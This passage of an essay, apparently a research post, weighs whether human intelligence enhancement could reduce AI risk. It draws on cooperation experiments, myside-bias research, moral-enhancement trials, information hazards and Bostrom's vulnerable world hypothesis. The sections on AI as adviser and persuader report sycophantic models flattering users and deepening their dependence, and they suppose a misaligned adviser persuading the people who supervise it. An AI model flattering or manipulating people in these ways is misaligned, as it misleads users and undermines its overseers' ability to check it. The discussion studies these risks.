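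The slowest step, waiting for enhanced children to grow up, is also the hardest for AI to speed up. Suppose that strong amplification needs 15 years of laboratory research, 5 years of safety trials and 22 years for the first children to grow up. If work started in 2027, enhanced researchers would appear in 2069. If AI made the laboratory research ten times faster, with the other stages unchanged, that research would take a year and a half and they would appear in 2055. Even if AI finished it instantly, they would not appear until 2054. Companies could shorten the trials by accepting more danger to the children, and competition might tempt them to do so.

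AI may also increase demand for enhancement. When Nucleus's founder, Kian Sadeghi, announced the new score, he wrote, "AI is rapidly getting smarter. Now, humanity can too." Parents who fear that machines will take their children's jobs may pay for even a small advantage. That fear could bring the industry customers and investors, whose money would help fund stronger methods, even though a gain of 7 points would not protect anyone from a system that outperforms the best professionals.

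An AI system able to solve the remaining biological problems might itself be close to advanced AI. If it soon surpassed human researchers, the enhancement it made possible would arrive after the most dangerous period, by which time people would have either learned to control AI or failed to. For AI to speed up enhancement without making it irrelevant, AI progress would have to stall for a long time at the level of a very good research assistant. A stall of 20 years or more would give selected children time to grow up, but a five-year stall could matter only for methods that work on adults.

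## Does greater intelligence bring better judgement?

Even if enhanced people arrived in time to influence AI, their intelligence would reduce the danger only if they used it well. Persson and Savulescu expect people's abilities to improve faster than their conduct, while Yudkowsky and Soares hope that people more intelligent than Einstein would catch their own mistakes. If judgement rises as fast as intelligence, enhancement narrows the gap between what people can do with a technology and how wisely they use it. Otherwise the gap widens, and enhancement could make a world with advanced AI more dangerous.

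### Intelligence, rationality, wisdom and motives

In most of the research, intelligence means the ability to solve the kind of problems found in IQ tests. Rationality is broader, and Stanovich, West and Toplak (2013), in *Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence*, describe it as having appropriate goals, acting suitably in light of them, and holding beliefs that fit the evidence. Psychologists who study wisdom look at how people handle uncertain problems in which interests conflict, especially whether they recognise the limits of their knowledge and consider other points of view. Motives, which determine whose welfare a person cares about, differ from all three.

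A developer deciding whether to launch an AI system could fail in any of these respects. Someone of limited intelligence might misread the safety tests. A brilliant but irrational developer might understand the tests but explain away bad results after promising investors a launch. An unwise developer might never ask how the risk looks to people outside the company, and a selfish one might know that the launch endangers strangers and go ahead anyway. Misreading the tests is the only one of these failures that a higher IQ would clearly help prevent.

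### Cooperation in repeated games

Some of the best evidence that intelligence improves conduct comes from the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2016) used a version in which each player earned 48 points if both cooperated and 25 if both defected. If only one defected, that player earned 50 and the other 12. Defecting always earns more points in a single round. But after each round there was a 75% chance of another with the same partner, so a game lasted four rounds on average. Against a partner who cooperates until the other player defects and then always defects, steady cooperation earns an average of 4 × 48 = 192 points, while constant defection earns 50 + 3 × 25 = 125.

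The experiment, in its different versions, involved 792 people, mostly students. In the main version, the researchers used test scores to divide players into a higher-IQ and a lower-IQ group, without telling the players how they had been divided. Both groups began by cooperating at similar rates. With experience, cooperation rose to 80 to 90% in the higher-IQ group but stayed at about 40% in the lower-IQ group.

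The difference seems to arise because intelligence helped people stick to a profitable plan, not because it gave them better motives. When asked afterwards, the two groups were about equally likely to say that they cooperated because it was right or because it felt nice. Players in the lower-IQ group more often defected just after both partners had cooperated, gaining 2 points immediately but losing much more later. In another game, where breaking a successful agreement brought no immediate gain, the groups cooperated equally.

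When the chance of another round fell to 50%, both groups cooperated much less, apart from one unusual higher-IQ session. Cooperation could still earn more, with 2 × 48 = 96 points against 50 + 25 = 75 for defection, but it had become riskier. If a partner either cooperates until betrayed or always defects, trying cooperation is worthwhile when the chance of a cooperative partner is above 16% in the longer game and 38% in the shorter one. Competition to build superintelligence may resemble the shorter game, because a company that expects to win outright has little reason to protect its future relations with rivals. The experiment therefore gives only limited support to the hope that smarter developers would restrain themselves.

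Enhancement might also reach some people long before others. *Intelligence, Errors and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2022) compared groups separated by IQ with mixed groups, using 214 people. The mixed groups cooperated more overall. Lower-IQ players learned to cooperate from higher-IQ partners and earned more than they did among themselves. Higher-IQ players earned less than in separate groups and were slower to forgive a partner who had defected.

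Those players did not know their partners' test scores. In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues (2023) showed players roughly how their partners had scored. Among the 100 people who played the prisoner's dilemma, this cut the odds of opening with cooperation by about 74%, which lowered the probability by roughly 12 percentage points. Cooperation fell most when the two scores were far apart. Higher-scoring players trusted lower-scoring partners less, and those partners earned less as a result. In a second game, partners had to agree on which of them would get the better outcome. Higher-scoring players insisted on their own preference more often but did not get it more often. When the researchers made the worse outcome much worse, knowing the scores no longer significantly disrupted agreement.

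The participants were students playing for about 12 euros each, so the size of the effect may not carry over to politics. Its direction is still worrying if enhancement is unequal, because people would often know or suspect who was enhanced, and agreements on AI may depend on trust between people of very different ability.

### Biased reasoning

Intelligence does much less to stop people from favouring what they already believe, a tendency psychologists call "myside bias". In one experiment that Stanovich and colleagues describe, American students read that a German car was eight times more likely than a typical family car to kill the occupants of another car in a crash. About 78% wanted the United States to ban it. Other students read that the car was an American Ford Explorer and that Germany was considering a ban. Only 51% of them supported the ban, although the danger was the same. Students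 above the median in intelligence showed as much bias as those below it.

The same researchers found myside bias on 15 policy questions, and the more intelligent students were no less biased on any of them. Earlier work had found that people with higher IQs gave more arguments on a disputed question, but that IQ was much less closely related to how many arguments they gave against their own side. A gifted AI researcher might therefore build an impressive case for a project without looking much harder than others for its flaws.

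Greater intelligence helps people set their opinions aside when they are told to. For example, more intelligent students are better at recognising that an argument with an absurd conclusion is logically valid, provided the instructions tell them to ignore whether the conclusion is true. They have more of the mental capacity needed to override a belief, but they don't seem more likely to notice when they should. In the British Psychological Society's *What intelligence tests miss*, Stanovich's group reports a similar pattern for several other errors, including being swayed by how a question is worded and judging a decision by its outcome. If enhanced people behaved the same way, they would correct more of the errors that others pointed out but would still overlook many that nobody pointed out.

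Suppose, with invented numbers, that launching an AI system carries a 20% risk of disaster. Wishful thinking lowers researchers' average estimate to 10%, and random mistakes spread their estimates around that average with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. About one researcher in six will then estimate the risk at 20% or more. If enhancement reduces the standard deviation to 2 points but leaves the wishful thinking unchanged, the typical error falls from 14 points to 10, so individual researchers become more accurate. But their estimates now cluster around 10%, so almost nobody thinks the risk is as high as it is, and outsiders may mistake the researchers' agreement for proof that they are right.

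University students vary less in intelligence than the general population, which can hide a correlation, but this probably does not explain the results. If the true correlation were 0.3 and the students' IQs had two-thirds of the normal spread, the correlation among them would still be about 0.2, whereas several of the studies found a correlation of zero.

### Wise reasoning

Psychologists have also tried to measure wisdom directly. In *A Route to Well-Being* (2013), Igor Grossmann and colleagues asked a random sample of American adults to discuss stories about social conflicts. Raters scored how far each person recognised the limits of their knowledge, considered other perspectives, expected change and looked for compromise. People who reasoned more wisely were more satisfied with their lives and had better relationships, while intelligence was unrelated to well-being. Wise reasoning therefore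 differs from intelligence, but a satisfying life is weak evidence that somebody would make good decisions about dangerous technology.

Wise reasoning also varies within the same person. In three experiments with 693 people, Grossmann and Ethan Kross (2014) found that participants reasoned more wisely about a friend's relationship problems than about their own. The difference disappeared when they considered their own problem from an outsider's point of view. AI developers are reasoning about their own projects, a situation in which people tend to reason less wisely. Asking them to take an outsider's view would cost much less than enhancing them and would work on adults, although the effect may not last when money and reputation are at stake.

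### What these studies cannot show about much smarter people

Nobody in these studies had received strong intelligence amplification. In the 2022 cooperation experiment, IQs in the higher group ranged from 102 to 127. A gain of 50 points would take an average person to 150. About one person in 2,300 has an IQ that high, so even a random sample of 792 people would probably include none.

If the pattern in the normal range did continue, judgement would still rise more slowly than intelligence. Suppose judgement were measured on a scale with the same spread as IQ, and the correlation between them were 0.3. A person 40 IQ points above average should score about 0.3 × 40 = 12 points above average in judgement. Only a perfect correlation would give the full 40. This gap doesn't prove that the person would be more dangerous, since nobody knows how much judgement each level of ability requires.

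A correlation may also have causes that enhancement would not reproduce. Attentive parents and good schools could raise both intelligence and judgement, for example, in which case a drug or an edited gene that raised only intelligence would leave judgement unchanged. But the relationship could also become stronger at higher levels of intelligence. Someone who could follow every step in a complicated chain of consequences might foresee disasters that others miss.

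*HIA and X-risk part 2* treats this uncertainty as a danger in itself. If very intelligent people share some strong tendency that nobody has yet observed, enhancement will give that tendency a large effect on the world. According to the paper, nobody has good reason to expect a beneficial effect, since most large, unplanned changes are harmful. Most random changes to a working machine damage it, but people would not choose enhancement at random. They could increase intelligence in smaller steps and study the results, if AI development left enough time.

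### "More capable but not wiser"

In the same essay, Benson-Tilsen lists a more specific objection, that raising IQ while leaving wisdom unchanged might be disastrous for a society that already endangers itself by developing technology competently but unwisely. He compares this to a three-year-old suddenly gaining an adult's strength. The child would do little damage if they also gained an adult's self-control, but the result would be disastrous if they didn't.

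The comparison shows that improving one ability can be harmful when another stays the same. Parents can restrain an ordinary three-year-old because they are stronger, and they would lose that advantage if the child became much stronger. But courts, colleagues and rivals could still restrain enhanced adults, and some of those people would be enhanced too. The comparison fits best where one person can do irreversible harm before anybody intervenes.

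Intelligence is easier to measure than wisdom, which makes an imbalance between them more likely. Benson-Tilsen says that a trait that is hard to measure is also hard to increase, and accepts that this could distort enhancement. Geneticists can look for variants associated with IQ because large numbers of people have taken cognitive tests, but no comparable data exist for wisdom. One reader of the essay wished for a "WQ" test of wisdom to complement IQ. The reader also thought wisdom was easier to teach than other kinds of intelligence, which suggests improving it through education while biotechnology raises IQ.

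The reader who remarked that almost nobody with a very high IQ works on AI risk added that ten years ago such people might simply not have thought about it, but that they no longer have that excuse. The reader concluded that intelligence adds surprisingly little to "strategic competence", the ability to see which problems matter most and act accordingly. On this view, enhancement would do little to fix humanity's main weakness and might create harder strategic problems.

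The low numbers alone do not support this conclusion. Suppose that one in 10,000 people with very high IQs works on AI risk, compared with one in a million of everyone else. People with very high IQs would then be 100 times more likely to work on it, even though almost none of them do. Measuring the effect of intelligence would require comparing the two rates and allowing for education, income and opportunity. But the low numbers do count against the hope that intelligence is enough. At a rate of one in 10,000, a million more people with very high IQs would add only 100 researchers.

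### The reply that judgement is partly a cognitive skill

Benson-Tilsen defines intelligence to include wisdom, good judgement and philosophical ability, but not kindness or conscientiousness. If enhancement improved everything in that definition, people would become wiser as well as more capable. But he accepts that enhancement would target IQ in practice, so the definition alone isn't enough to answer the objection that people might become more capable without becoming wiser.

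There is some evidence that thinking and conduct depend on each other. *Smarter Than Thou, Holier Than Thou* (Pavarini, McKeown and Singh, 2018) reviews experiments in which tired people cheated more and people trained to focus and calm their minds were more likely to give up a seat to someone in pain. A drug that improved wakefulness or attention might therefore improve behaviour without changing anyone's values. Better behaviour may also improve thinking, since young children who helped and shared more did better at school as teenagers.

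Some of this evidence now looks weak. The review relies partly on experiments in which people behaved worse after a demanding mental task had supposedly used up their self-control. A 2016 replication in 23 laboratories, led by Martin Hagger, found that such tasks had almost no effect on later self-control. Pavarini and colleagues also say that cognitive enhancement does not necessarily improve moral behaviour, and that some exceptionally gifted people behave very badly.

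The reply is still partly right. The cooperation experiments show that intelligence can help people follow a good plan, and the research on bias shows that it can help them correct an error once they are looking for it. Neither shows that more intelligent people choose better aims or look for their own errors more often. Strong enhancement would probably improve some parts of judgement but leave the most important failures in place, so it could help an institution that is already careful without making a reckless one more cautious.

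### Trials of moral enhancers

Drugs might give people good motives if intelligence doesn't. Researchers have focused most on oxytocin, a hormone involved in childbirth and bonding. In *Oxytocin Increases Trust in Humans* (2005), Michael Kosfeld and colleagues gave men a nasal spray of either oxytocin or a placebo. Each man then decided how much money to send to a stranger, knowing that the experimenters would triple it and that the stranger could keep it all. Of the 29 men given oxytocin, 13 sent the maximum, compared with 6 of the 29 given the placebo.

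In 2020 Carolyn Declerck and colleagues published a replication with 677 participants, designed to be large enough to detect the original effect, and found no increase in trust. Even if oxytocin did reliably increase trust, that might not be a moral improvement, because trusting a dishonest person can be a mistake. Other early experiments suggested that oxytocin made people favour their own group, the kind of partiality that Persson and Savulescu want to reduce.

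Drugs that act on serotonin, a chemical messenger in the brain, have changed people's moral judgements and choices in experiments. Molly Crockett and colleagues reported in 2010 that a single dose of citalopram, an antidepressant, made healthy volunteers less willing to approve of harming one person to save several. In a 2015 experiment, volunteers could earn money by allowing electric shocks to themselves or to a stranger. Those who had taken citalopram gave up about 73 pence per shock to spare the stranger, compared with about 44 pence for those who had taken a placebo.

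These volunteers took one dose and made decisions in a laboratory, so the experiments do not show that years of treatment would make anyone a better person. Nobody appears to have repeated them on the scale of the oxytocin replication. Greater reluctance to cause harm also isn't always an improvement. Harris argues that people are sometimes morally obliged to hurt someone, for example in defence of others, and that stronger empathy could stop them. An official might similarly hesitate to shut down a dangerous AI system because hospitals depend on it. No drug tested so far could fill the role that Persson and Savulescu assign to moral enhancement.

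### AI as an adviser

An AI system might supply better judgement without changing anyone's brain. Alberto Giubilini and Savulescu proposed an "artificial moral advisor" in 2018. Users would tell the system which moral principles they accepted, and it would gather the relevant facts and identify the action that best fitted those principles. Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers suggested in 2020 that the system should act more like Socrates, asking for reasons and pointing out contradictions while leaving the conclusion to the user.

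The Socratic adviser fits the research on bias better than one that applies the user's principles, which might merely help a biased person reach the answer they prefer. Intelligent people can set their opinions aside when told to, so an adviser that told them to argue the other side at the right moment would give them the prompt they usually lack. If such prompts worked, enhanced people might benefit from them more than others, and combining enhancement with AI would improve judgement more than either alone.

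The evidence so far is mixed. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The losses were mostly in tasks that involved making a decision. Working together tended to help when people were better than the AI, but when the AI was better, people tended to make the result worse. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, so they involved much weaker systems than today's. Better AI could make it harder for people to know when to reject its advice, because they would have more difficulty recognising the rare cases in which it was wrong.

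Chatbots can also change moral opinions without improving them. In a 2023 experiment by Sebastian Krügel and colleagues, 767 Americans read advice from ChatGPT on whether to sacrifice one person to save five. ChatGPT had argued for both sides on different occasions, and participants tended to follow whichever advice they saw, even when they knew it came from a chatbot. Most underestimated how much the advice influenced them.

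An adviser that flatters people could do more lasting damage. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Myra Cheng and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 leading AI models approved of users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, flattering answers made people surer that they were right in a personal conflict and less willing to resolve it. Participants also rated these answers as better and trusted them more. Grossmann and Kross achieved the opposite effect by asking people to take an outsider's view, but companies that want satisfied customers have a reason to provide flattery.

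### AI as a persuader

Besides telling people what they want to hear, AI can change their minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. They compared AI systems with ordinary people, winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and debaters from world championships. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive, even though the experts chose their own topics, did research beforehand, practised for hours and could win bonuses of £1,000. In the last experiment, the AI systems were more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

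The AI's advantage came mainly from producing more information more quickly. When the researchers limited it to the speed and message length of a person, coached experts could match it. If the planned interfaces between brains and AI systems let people absorb information much faster, they could remove one of the few limits that brought the AI down to the level of a human expert. The experiments tested only written conversation, so it is unknown whether an implant would have this effect.

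Persuasion can lead people to true beliefs, and a charity's donors may be glad someone convinced them. But a larger 2025 study by Hackenburg and others, with almost 77,000 participants, found that the training and prompting methods that made AI more persuasive also tended to make its claims less accurate. A misaligned adviser, or one that seemed honest but whose owner wanted a particular decision, could use its persuasive skill on the people who supervise it.

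Whether higher intelligence would protect them is an open question. An enhanced official could check more of the adviser's claims and spot more of its logical mistakes. But the evidence on myside bias suggests that the official might check least carefully when the adviser supported something they already believed, such as the safety of their own project. An organisation could respond by having a separately built system argue against the adviser and recording how often each is right. This record would work well for frequent decisions with quick results, but it would be much less useful for deciding whether to launch a superintelligence, because that decision might have no precedent.

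## How the literature on dangerous knowledge treats the gap between capability and wise use

An official or engineer can be intelligent and still have poor judgement. For about a century, writers have worried that whole societies have a similar problem, because they gain new powers faster than they learn to use them well. Most of these writers were thinking of bombs, germs or machines, and the policies that grew out of their worries control particular inventions, experiments and documents. Intelligence helps people with all of these, so it is much harder to control in the same way.

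### What people have thought was missing

In 1923 the biochemist J. B. S. Haldane lectured in Cambridge on the future of science and published the lecture as *Daedalus*. He predicted that babies would one day develop outside the womb, and that a small group of people chosen for their abilities would be the parents of each generation. He knew that science could make existing injustices worse, but he thought it would eventually make them so bad that ordinary people would refuse to put up with them, forcing morality to catch up with technology.

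Bertrand Russell wrote *Icarus* in 1924 as a reply to J.B.S. Haldane's *Daedalus*. Russell thought science had given people more power but no more kindness or self-control, and he expected dominant groups to use it for themselves. He considered a form of moral enhancement, in which scientists kidnap the world's rulers and inject them with a substance that makes them benevolent, but he objected that only scientists who were already kind would want to do this. Others would choose to earn more by making soldiers fiercer. He placed more hope in a world government, even one that began with a single country dominating the rest.

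Haldane's optimism suits harms that are visible and leave people time to react, such as working conditions in early factories, but not a catastrophe that leaves nobody to learn from it. After nuclear weapons made such a catastrophe possible in 1945, John von Neumann wrote the essay *Can We Survive Technology?* (1955), which Nielsen (2024) quotes at length in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*. Von Neumann argued that useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that nobody can separate them, so there is no general cure, only a long series of small, correct decisions. He wrote that this would require the human qualities of "patience, flexibility, intelligence", of which cognitive enhancement aims directly only at intelligence.

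The philosopher Hans Jonas thought the missing quality was foresight. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), he argued that traditional ethics dealt with people close by and consequences anyone could see, while modern technology affects distant generations in ways nobody can predict. He wanted people to give more weight to forecasts of disaster than to forecasts of benefit. He discussed life extension, behaviour control and genetic engineering as examples of the new powers. His rule gives little guidance when holding back could also end in disaster, which was Fenton's point about treating a world without enhancement as safe.

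Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, argued in *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (*Wired*, 2000) that people needed the restraint to leave some things undiscovered. Nuclear weapons need rare materials and large factories, but he feared that knowledge alone might be enough to misuse genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, some of which could also copy themselves. He called on scientists to give up the most dangerous research. He also doubted that people who transferred themselves into machines would still be human.

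Two more recent writers compare humanity to an adolescent. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord, who developed the reversal test with Bostrom, put the chance of an existential catastrophe within the next century at about one in six. He blames a shortage of wisdom more than an excess of technology, and wants humanity to make itself safe, then take a long time to decide what future it wants. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, published *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026. He doubts that present social and political systems are mature enough for the power AI will soon give them. He thinks a halt is unrealistic and instead proposes measures such as transparency laws and limits on chip exports, partly to gain time. His company builds the technology, so he has an interest in avoiding a halt. He also warns that AI might speed up biology enough for people to learn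 to raise human intelligence, which could make them less stable or more inclined to seek power.

How promising enhancement looks depends on which of these writers is right. If people lack kindness, a higher IQ does little to help. If they lack foresight, more intelligent people might supply some of it. If institutions lack time, enhancement helps only if it speeds them up at least as much as it speeds up laboratories, and some of Benson-Tilsen's counterarguments suggest that it would speed up laboratories more.

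The gap between capability and wise use may not be growing. Nielsen points out that individuals have become far more powerful over the past four centuries, yet violence has declined and most people are much safer. A common explanation is that cooperation and institutions improved faster than the means of doing harm. He still expects somebody to discover what he calls "recipes for ruin", instructions that are simple and cheap to follow and would let an ordinary person cause a catastrophe. The historical record is reassuring about dangers that societies survived and then corrected, but it contains no example of such a recipe.

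### True information that can do harm

An information hazard is a risk that arises from the spread of true information. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) distinguishes several kinds by what people pass on. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly germ. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, and showing that something is possible can be enough to create one. An attention hazard arises when someone points out which public facts are the most dangerous, saving an attacker a long search. Clumsy secrecy can also create an attention hazard, because it suggests that the hidden idea is valuable.

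Whether an idea is dangerous without its details depends on who receives it. Bostrom notes that a general idea may be all the guidance a suitably prepared developer needs. Cognitive enhancement would enable more people to work from a general idea alone, and a capable AI system could supply the missing details to people who could not. Both would make withholding details less useful.

This effect could be surprisingly large, because a small change in an average makes a large difference at the extremes. Suppose, for illustration, that only people with an IQ above 145, about 0.13% of the population, could reconstruct a certain method from a published summary. If everyone gained 5 points, that share would almost triple to 0.38%, and if everyone gained 15 points, it would rise 17-fold to 2.3%. In practice, training and equipment also matter, and embryo selection has reached very few people. An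 AI system that could reconstruct the method for any user would remove the threshold without raising anyone's IQ.

Bostrom's list includes a category for dangers that come from the cognitive sophistication of an AI program, but he explains in a footnote that he left out one for intelligence in general because the risks would be too varied for the category to be informative. He mentions genetic engineering and neural implants among the technologies that might help a regime monitor or modify people's behaviour, and in the worst case make totalitarian rule permanent. He treats them there as products of dangerous knowledge. Their other role, making people better at using other dangerous knowledge, is harder to place in his list.

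Bostrom argues that the best response to dangerous information is often to do nothing rather than keep it secret, because ignorance has its own dangers. When partial information causes the harm, people may need more information. Officials can also use secrecy to gain status or hide mistakes. One milder alternative to censorship is to spend less on producing certain kinds of information.

### The bird flu papers

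The best-known test of these ideas began in 2011. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, altered H5N1 bird flu so it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 seldom infected people, but more than half of those with confirmed infections had died. The researchers wanted to know whether the virus could evolve to cause a pandemic, and which changes to look for in wild viruses. This is a typical dual-use problem, because the same knowledge could help health officials and attackers.

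In December 2011 the US government's advisory board on biosecurity recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish the conclusions without the methods. In January flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in this kind of work, but the pause lasted about a year. Experts who met at the World Health Organization in February preferred full publication. The board then reviewed revised versions of the papers and changed its mind, unanimously in Kawaoka's case and by 12 votes to 6 in Fouchier's. Both papers had appeared by the end of June 2012.

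In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom suggests that the attempt at self-censorship may have done more harm than good, because the public argument drew extra attention to the results. He adds that few scientific communities have the culture, incentives or expertise to handle such information. Even if several journals agreed on a standard, a frustrated author could go to another journal or post the paper online.

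The last problem is an example of the "unilateralist's curse", which arises when any one of several well-meaning people can act alone. Suppose that publishing a paper would be a mistake, and that each of ten editors has an independent 20% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one publishes it is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. If enhancement halved each editor's chance of error, this would fall only to 65%. If the editors instead kept their present judgement but agreed to publish only when at least six approved, it would fall to 0.6%. In this example, the agreement reduces the risk of publication much more than better judgement alone does. The agreement would help less if the editors shared a bias, because their mistakes would no longer be independent.

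### Lists of germs and experiments

The US government introduced a policy on dual-use research in March 2012, while the dispute continued. It required agencies to review any research they funded that involved one of 15 listed germs and toxins and one of seven types of experiment. The White House issued a new version in May 2024 that covered many more germs and required closer review of work that might create a pathogen able to cause a pandemic.

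The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that makes germs more harmful in specified ways. He gave officials 120 days to replace the policy, and they missed the deadline. The rules are therefore less settled than before, but both the policy and the order define the problem by naming germs, experiments and outcomes.

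Such definitions are practical because a committee can read a research proposal and decide whether they apply. Nobody could write a similar list for intelligence. An extra 20 IQ points would help somebody design a vaccine as much as a weapon, and most of what an enhanced person did with them would be harmless. A laboratory could study ways to raise intelligence without handling any listed germ, even if its work eventually made every listed experiment easier.

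Some controls would still work against more intelligent people. US institutions that handle dangerous pathogens must assess the suitability of employees who have access to them, and federal agencies vet the same employees. Bostrom points out that a dangerous person can look for a country with laxer rules, and that the system concentrates on biological materials when the main worry is increasingly information. Cognitive enhancement and AI make the second weakness more serious because they can replace missing instructions. They can't replace a missing sample or machine, although a clever person may find a way to obtain one. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that customers need not own the equipment. This would obstruct attackers without relying on secrecy.

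### A world vulnerable to its own inventions

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it. According to his vulnerable world hypothesis, if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or the loss of half of global economic output for more than a decade. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

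The condition that he thinks the world would have to leave is the "semi-anarchic default condition", which has three features:

- Governments cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from committing acts that almost everyone condemns.
- No institution can reliably solve global problems when countries' vital interests conflict.
- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many act mainly out of self-interest, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

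Bostrom describes four ways a technology could be devastating under these conditions. The last column of the table applies these types to cognitive enhancement and is not part of his work.

| What goes wrong | Bostrom's imaginary example | Who does the damage | What more intelligent people might change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass destruction becomes easy (type 1) | Anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery | A few destructive individuals | More people could discover or use the method, and more could work on defences |
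| Mass destruction becomes rewarding (type 2a) | A nuclear first strike is safe for the attacker | A few powerful states | They might design better treaties, but the incentives would remain |
| Small harms add up (type 2b) | Global warming is several times worse | Millions of people with ordinary motives | They might invent cleaner substitutes |
| A hidden danger comes to light too late (type 0) | A physics experiment destroys the planet | Well-meaning people who miss the danger | They might notice the flaw first, but might also run more experiments |

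The case for enhancement looks strongest when the danger is hidden. In 1954, American scientists predicted that a hydrogen bomb test would release the energy of about 6 megatons of TNT, and at most 8. It released 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one ingredient would not contribute. People better at noticing their own false assumptions might have caught the mistake. Yudkowsky and Soares hope for the same ability in alignment researchers.

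Developers racing to build superintelligence might fully understand the danger. Bostrom describes such a race as a possible case of destructive incentives, in which the leading developer must either launch an unsafe system or lose its lead to a rival willing to take a greater risk. More intelligence would help the developers only if it helped them reach an agreement that each could trust.

Joining people to AI systems could cause small harms that add up. Each official who relied on an interface with an AI would gain something and weaken independent oversight only slightly. If nearly every official did so, there might be nobody left to notice when the AI was wrong.

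Enhancement would also let people draw from the urn faster. That alone does not change which balls are in it, so if one is black, people who keep drawing will eventually reach it. As with AI and alignment, the effect on risk depends on whether enhancement brings protection forward by more than it brings the danger forward.

### Changing people's motives

Bostrom considers four responses to a vulnerable world: restricting technological development, changing the spread of human motives, establishing extremely effective policing, and establishing effective global government. He thinks restricting all technology is hopeless and would itself be an existential catastrophe if it succeeded, though he supports slowing especially dangerous lines of work. This position partly defends Joy, who also called for relinquishing only some technologies.

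Changing motives amounts to worldwide moral enhancement, and Bostrom cites Persson and Savulescu when he discusses it. He expects it to help little where destruction is easy. He estimates that even halving the number of people who would destroy civilisation might reduce this kind of risk by only 5 or 10%.

Halving the number of destructive people may do little to prevent a future catastrophe, because nobody knows how many such people it would require. Suppose the number needed could be anything from one to a million, a range of six factors of ten, each equally likely. Halving the number of destructive people lowers it by only 0.3 of a factor of ten, since the logarithm of 2 is about 0.3, so it would prevent the catastrophe in about 0.3/6 = 5% of cases. If the range covered only three factors of ten, the figure would be 10%. Persson and Savulescu's problem of many actors supports the same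 conclusion, but this version doesn't require estimating how likely each person is to attack.

Ordinary self-interest is the difficulty when many small harms add up. Bostrom imagines an action that saves each person who takes it a share of their income but devastates civilisation if half the population takes it. He thinks a saving of less than 1% might be enough to tempt that many people. If moral enhancement doubled the temptation people could resist, from 1% of income to 2%, it would prevent disaster only when the saving was between those figures. A brain interface that raised its user's earnings by 20% would be far above that range.

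Moral enhancement has better prospects when only a few people can do the damage. Rival nuclear powers would be much less tempted to strike first if they felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do. In the first years of a dangerous technology, perhaps only scientists in certain laboratories can use it, and selecting staff carefully could reduce the risk while others prepare defences. Russell's imaginary injection for the world's rulers was therefore aimed at a more promising group than Persson and Savulescu's compulsory programme for everyone. But heads of government would still have to accept the injection, and a leader who became gentler while a rival did not might leave their country less safe.

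Bostrom allows for one indirect benefit of making many people slightly kinder, even if some potential mass murderers went untreated. Societies might cooperate more, which would make effective global institutions easier to create.

### Surveillance and the danger of tyranny

Bostrom thinks only extremely effective policing could offer general protection where destruction is easy. He illustrates this with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a collar with cameras and microphones. He calls the collar a "freedom tag", deliberately echoing Orwell. AI software interprets the recordings as they arrive, and officers investigate anything suspicious. He calculates that monitoring everyone in the world would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of global economic output.

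He lists serious objections himself. A despotic government could use the system to prevent rebellion, and an intolerant majority could use it to impose its beliefs on everyone. People who knew that everything they said was recorded might stop expressing unusual opinions. A world government could fall into the hands of an extreme movement, with no rival countries left to show a better way.

Waiting until a danger appears might avoid these drawbacks, but such a system would take years to build, and there might be only days of warning. Bostrom therefore considers building it in advance and leaving most of it switched off. He acknowledges that this would create "turnkey totalitarianism", since a later government would only have to switch it on. Technical safeguards could help, for example by requiring several independent organisations to approve each search. But these organisations would have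 to remain independent for decades, including during emergencies when people demand quick action.

Bostrom says that the vulnerable world hypothesis gives one reason in favour of surveillance, to be weighed against others, but he does not say that surveillance is desirable overall. Nielsen is interested in forms of surveillance that could be shown to be beneficial, but in *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024) he expects surveillance to increase risk by default.

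Enhancement and AI could together push societies towards such a system. If ordinary people gained the abilities of today's best scientists, governments would have a stronger reason to monitor everyone. AI would make that monitoring affordable, and brain interfaces might record what a collar cannot. A society that protected itself from destructive individuals in this way could end up under a government that nobody could remove. Enhanced plotters might also be harder to detect, because they could learn what the software treats as suspicious and avoid it.

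### Choosing which technologies come first

A less drastic policy is differential technological development, which Bostrom recommended in *Superintelligence*. It aims to have protective technologies ready before dangerous ones. The general idea is very old. In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg describes how the Mohists of ancient China tried to dissuade rulers from attacking other states, and how they spread knowledge of city defense to make aggression impractical.

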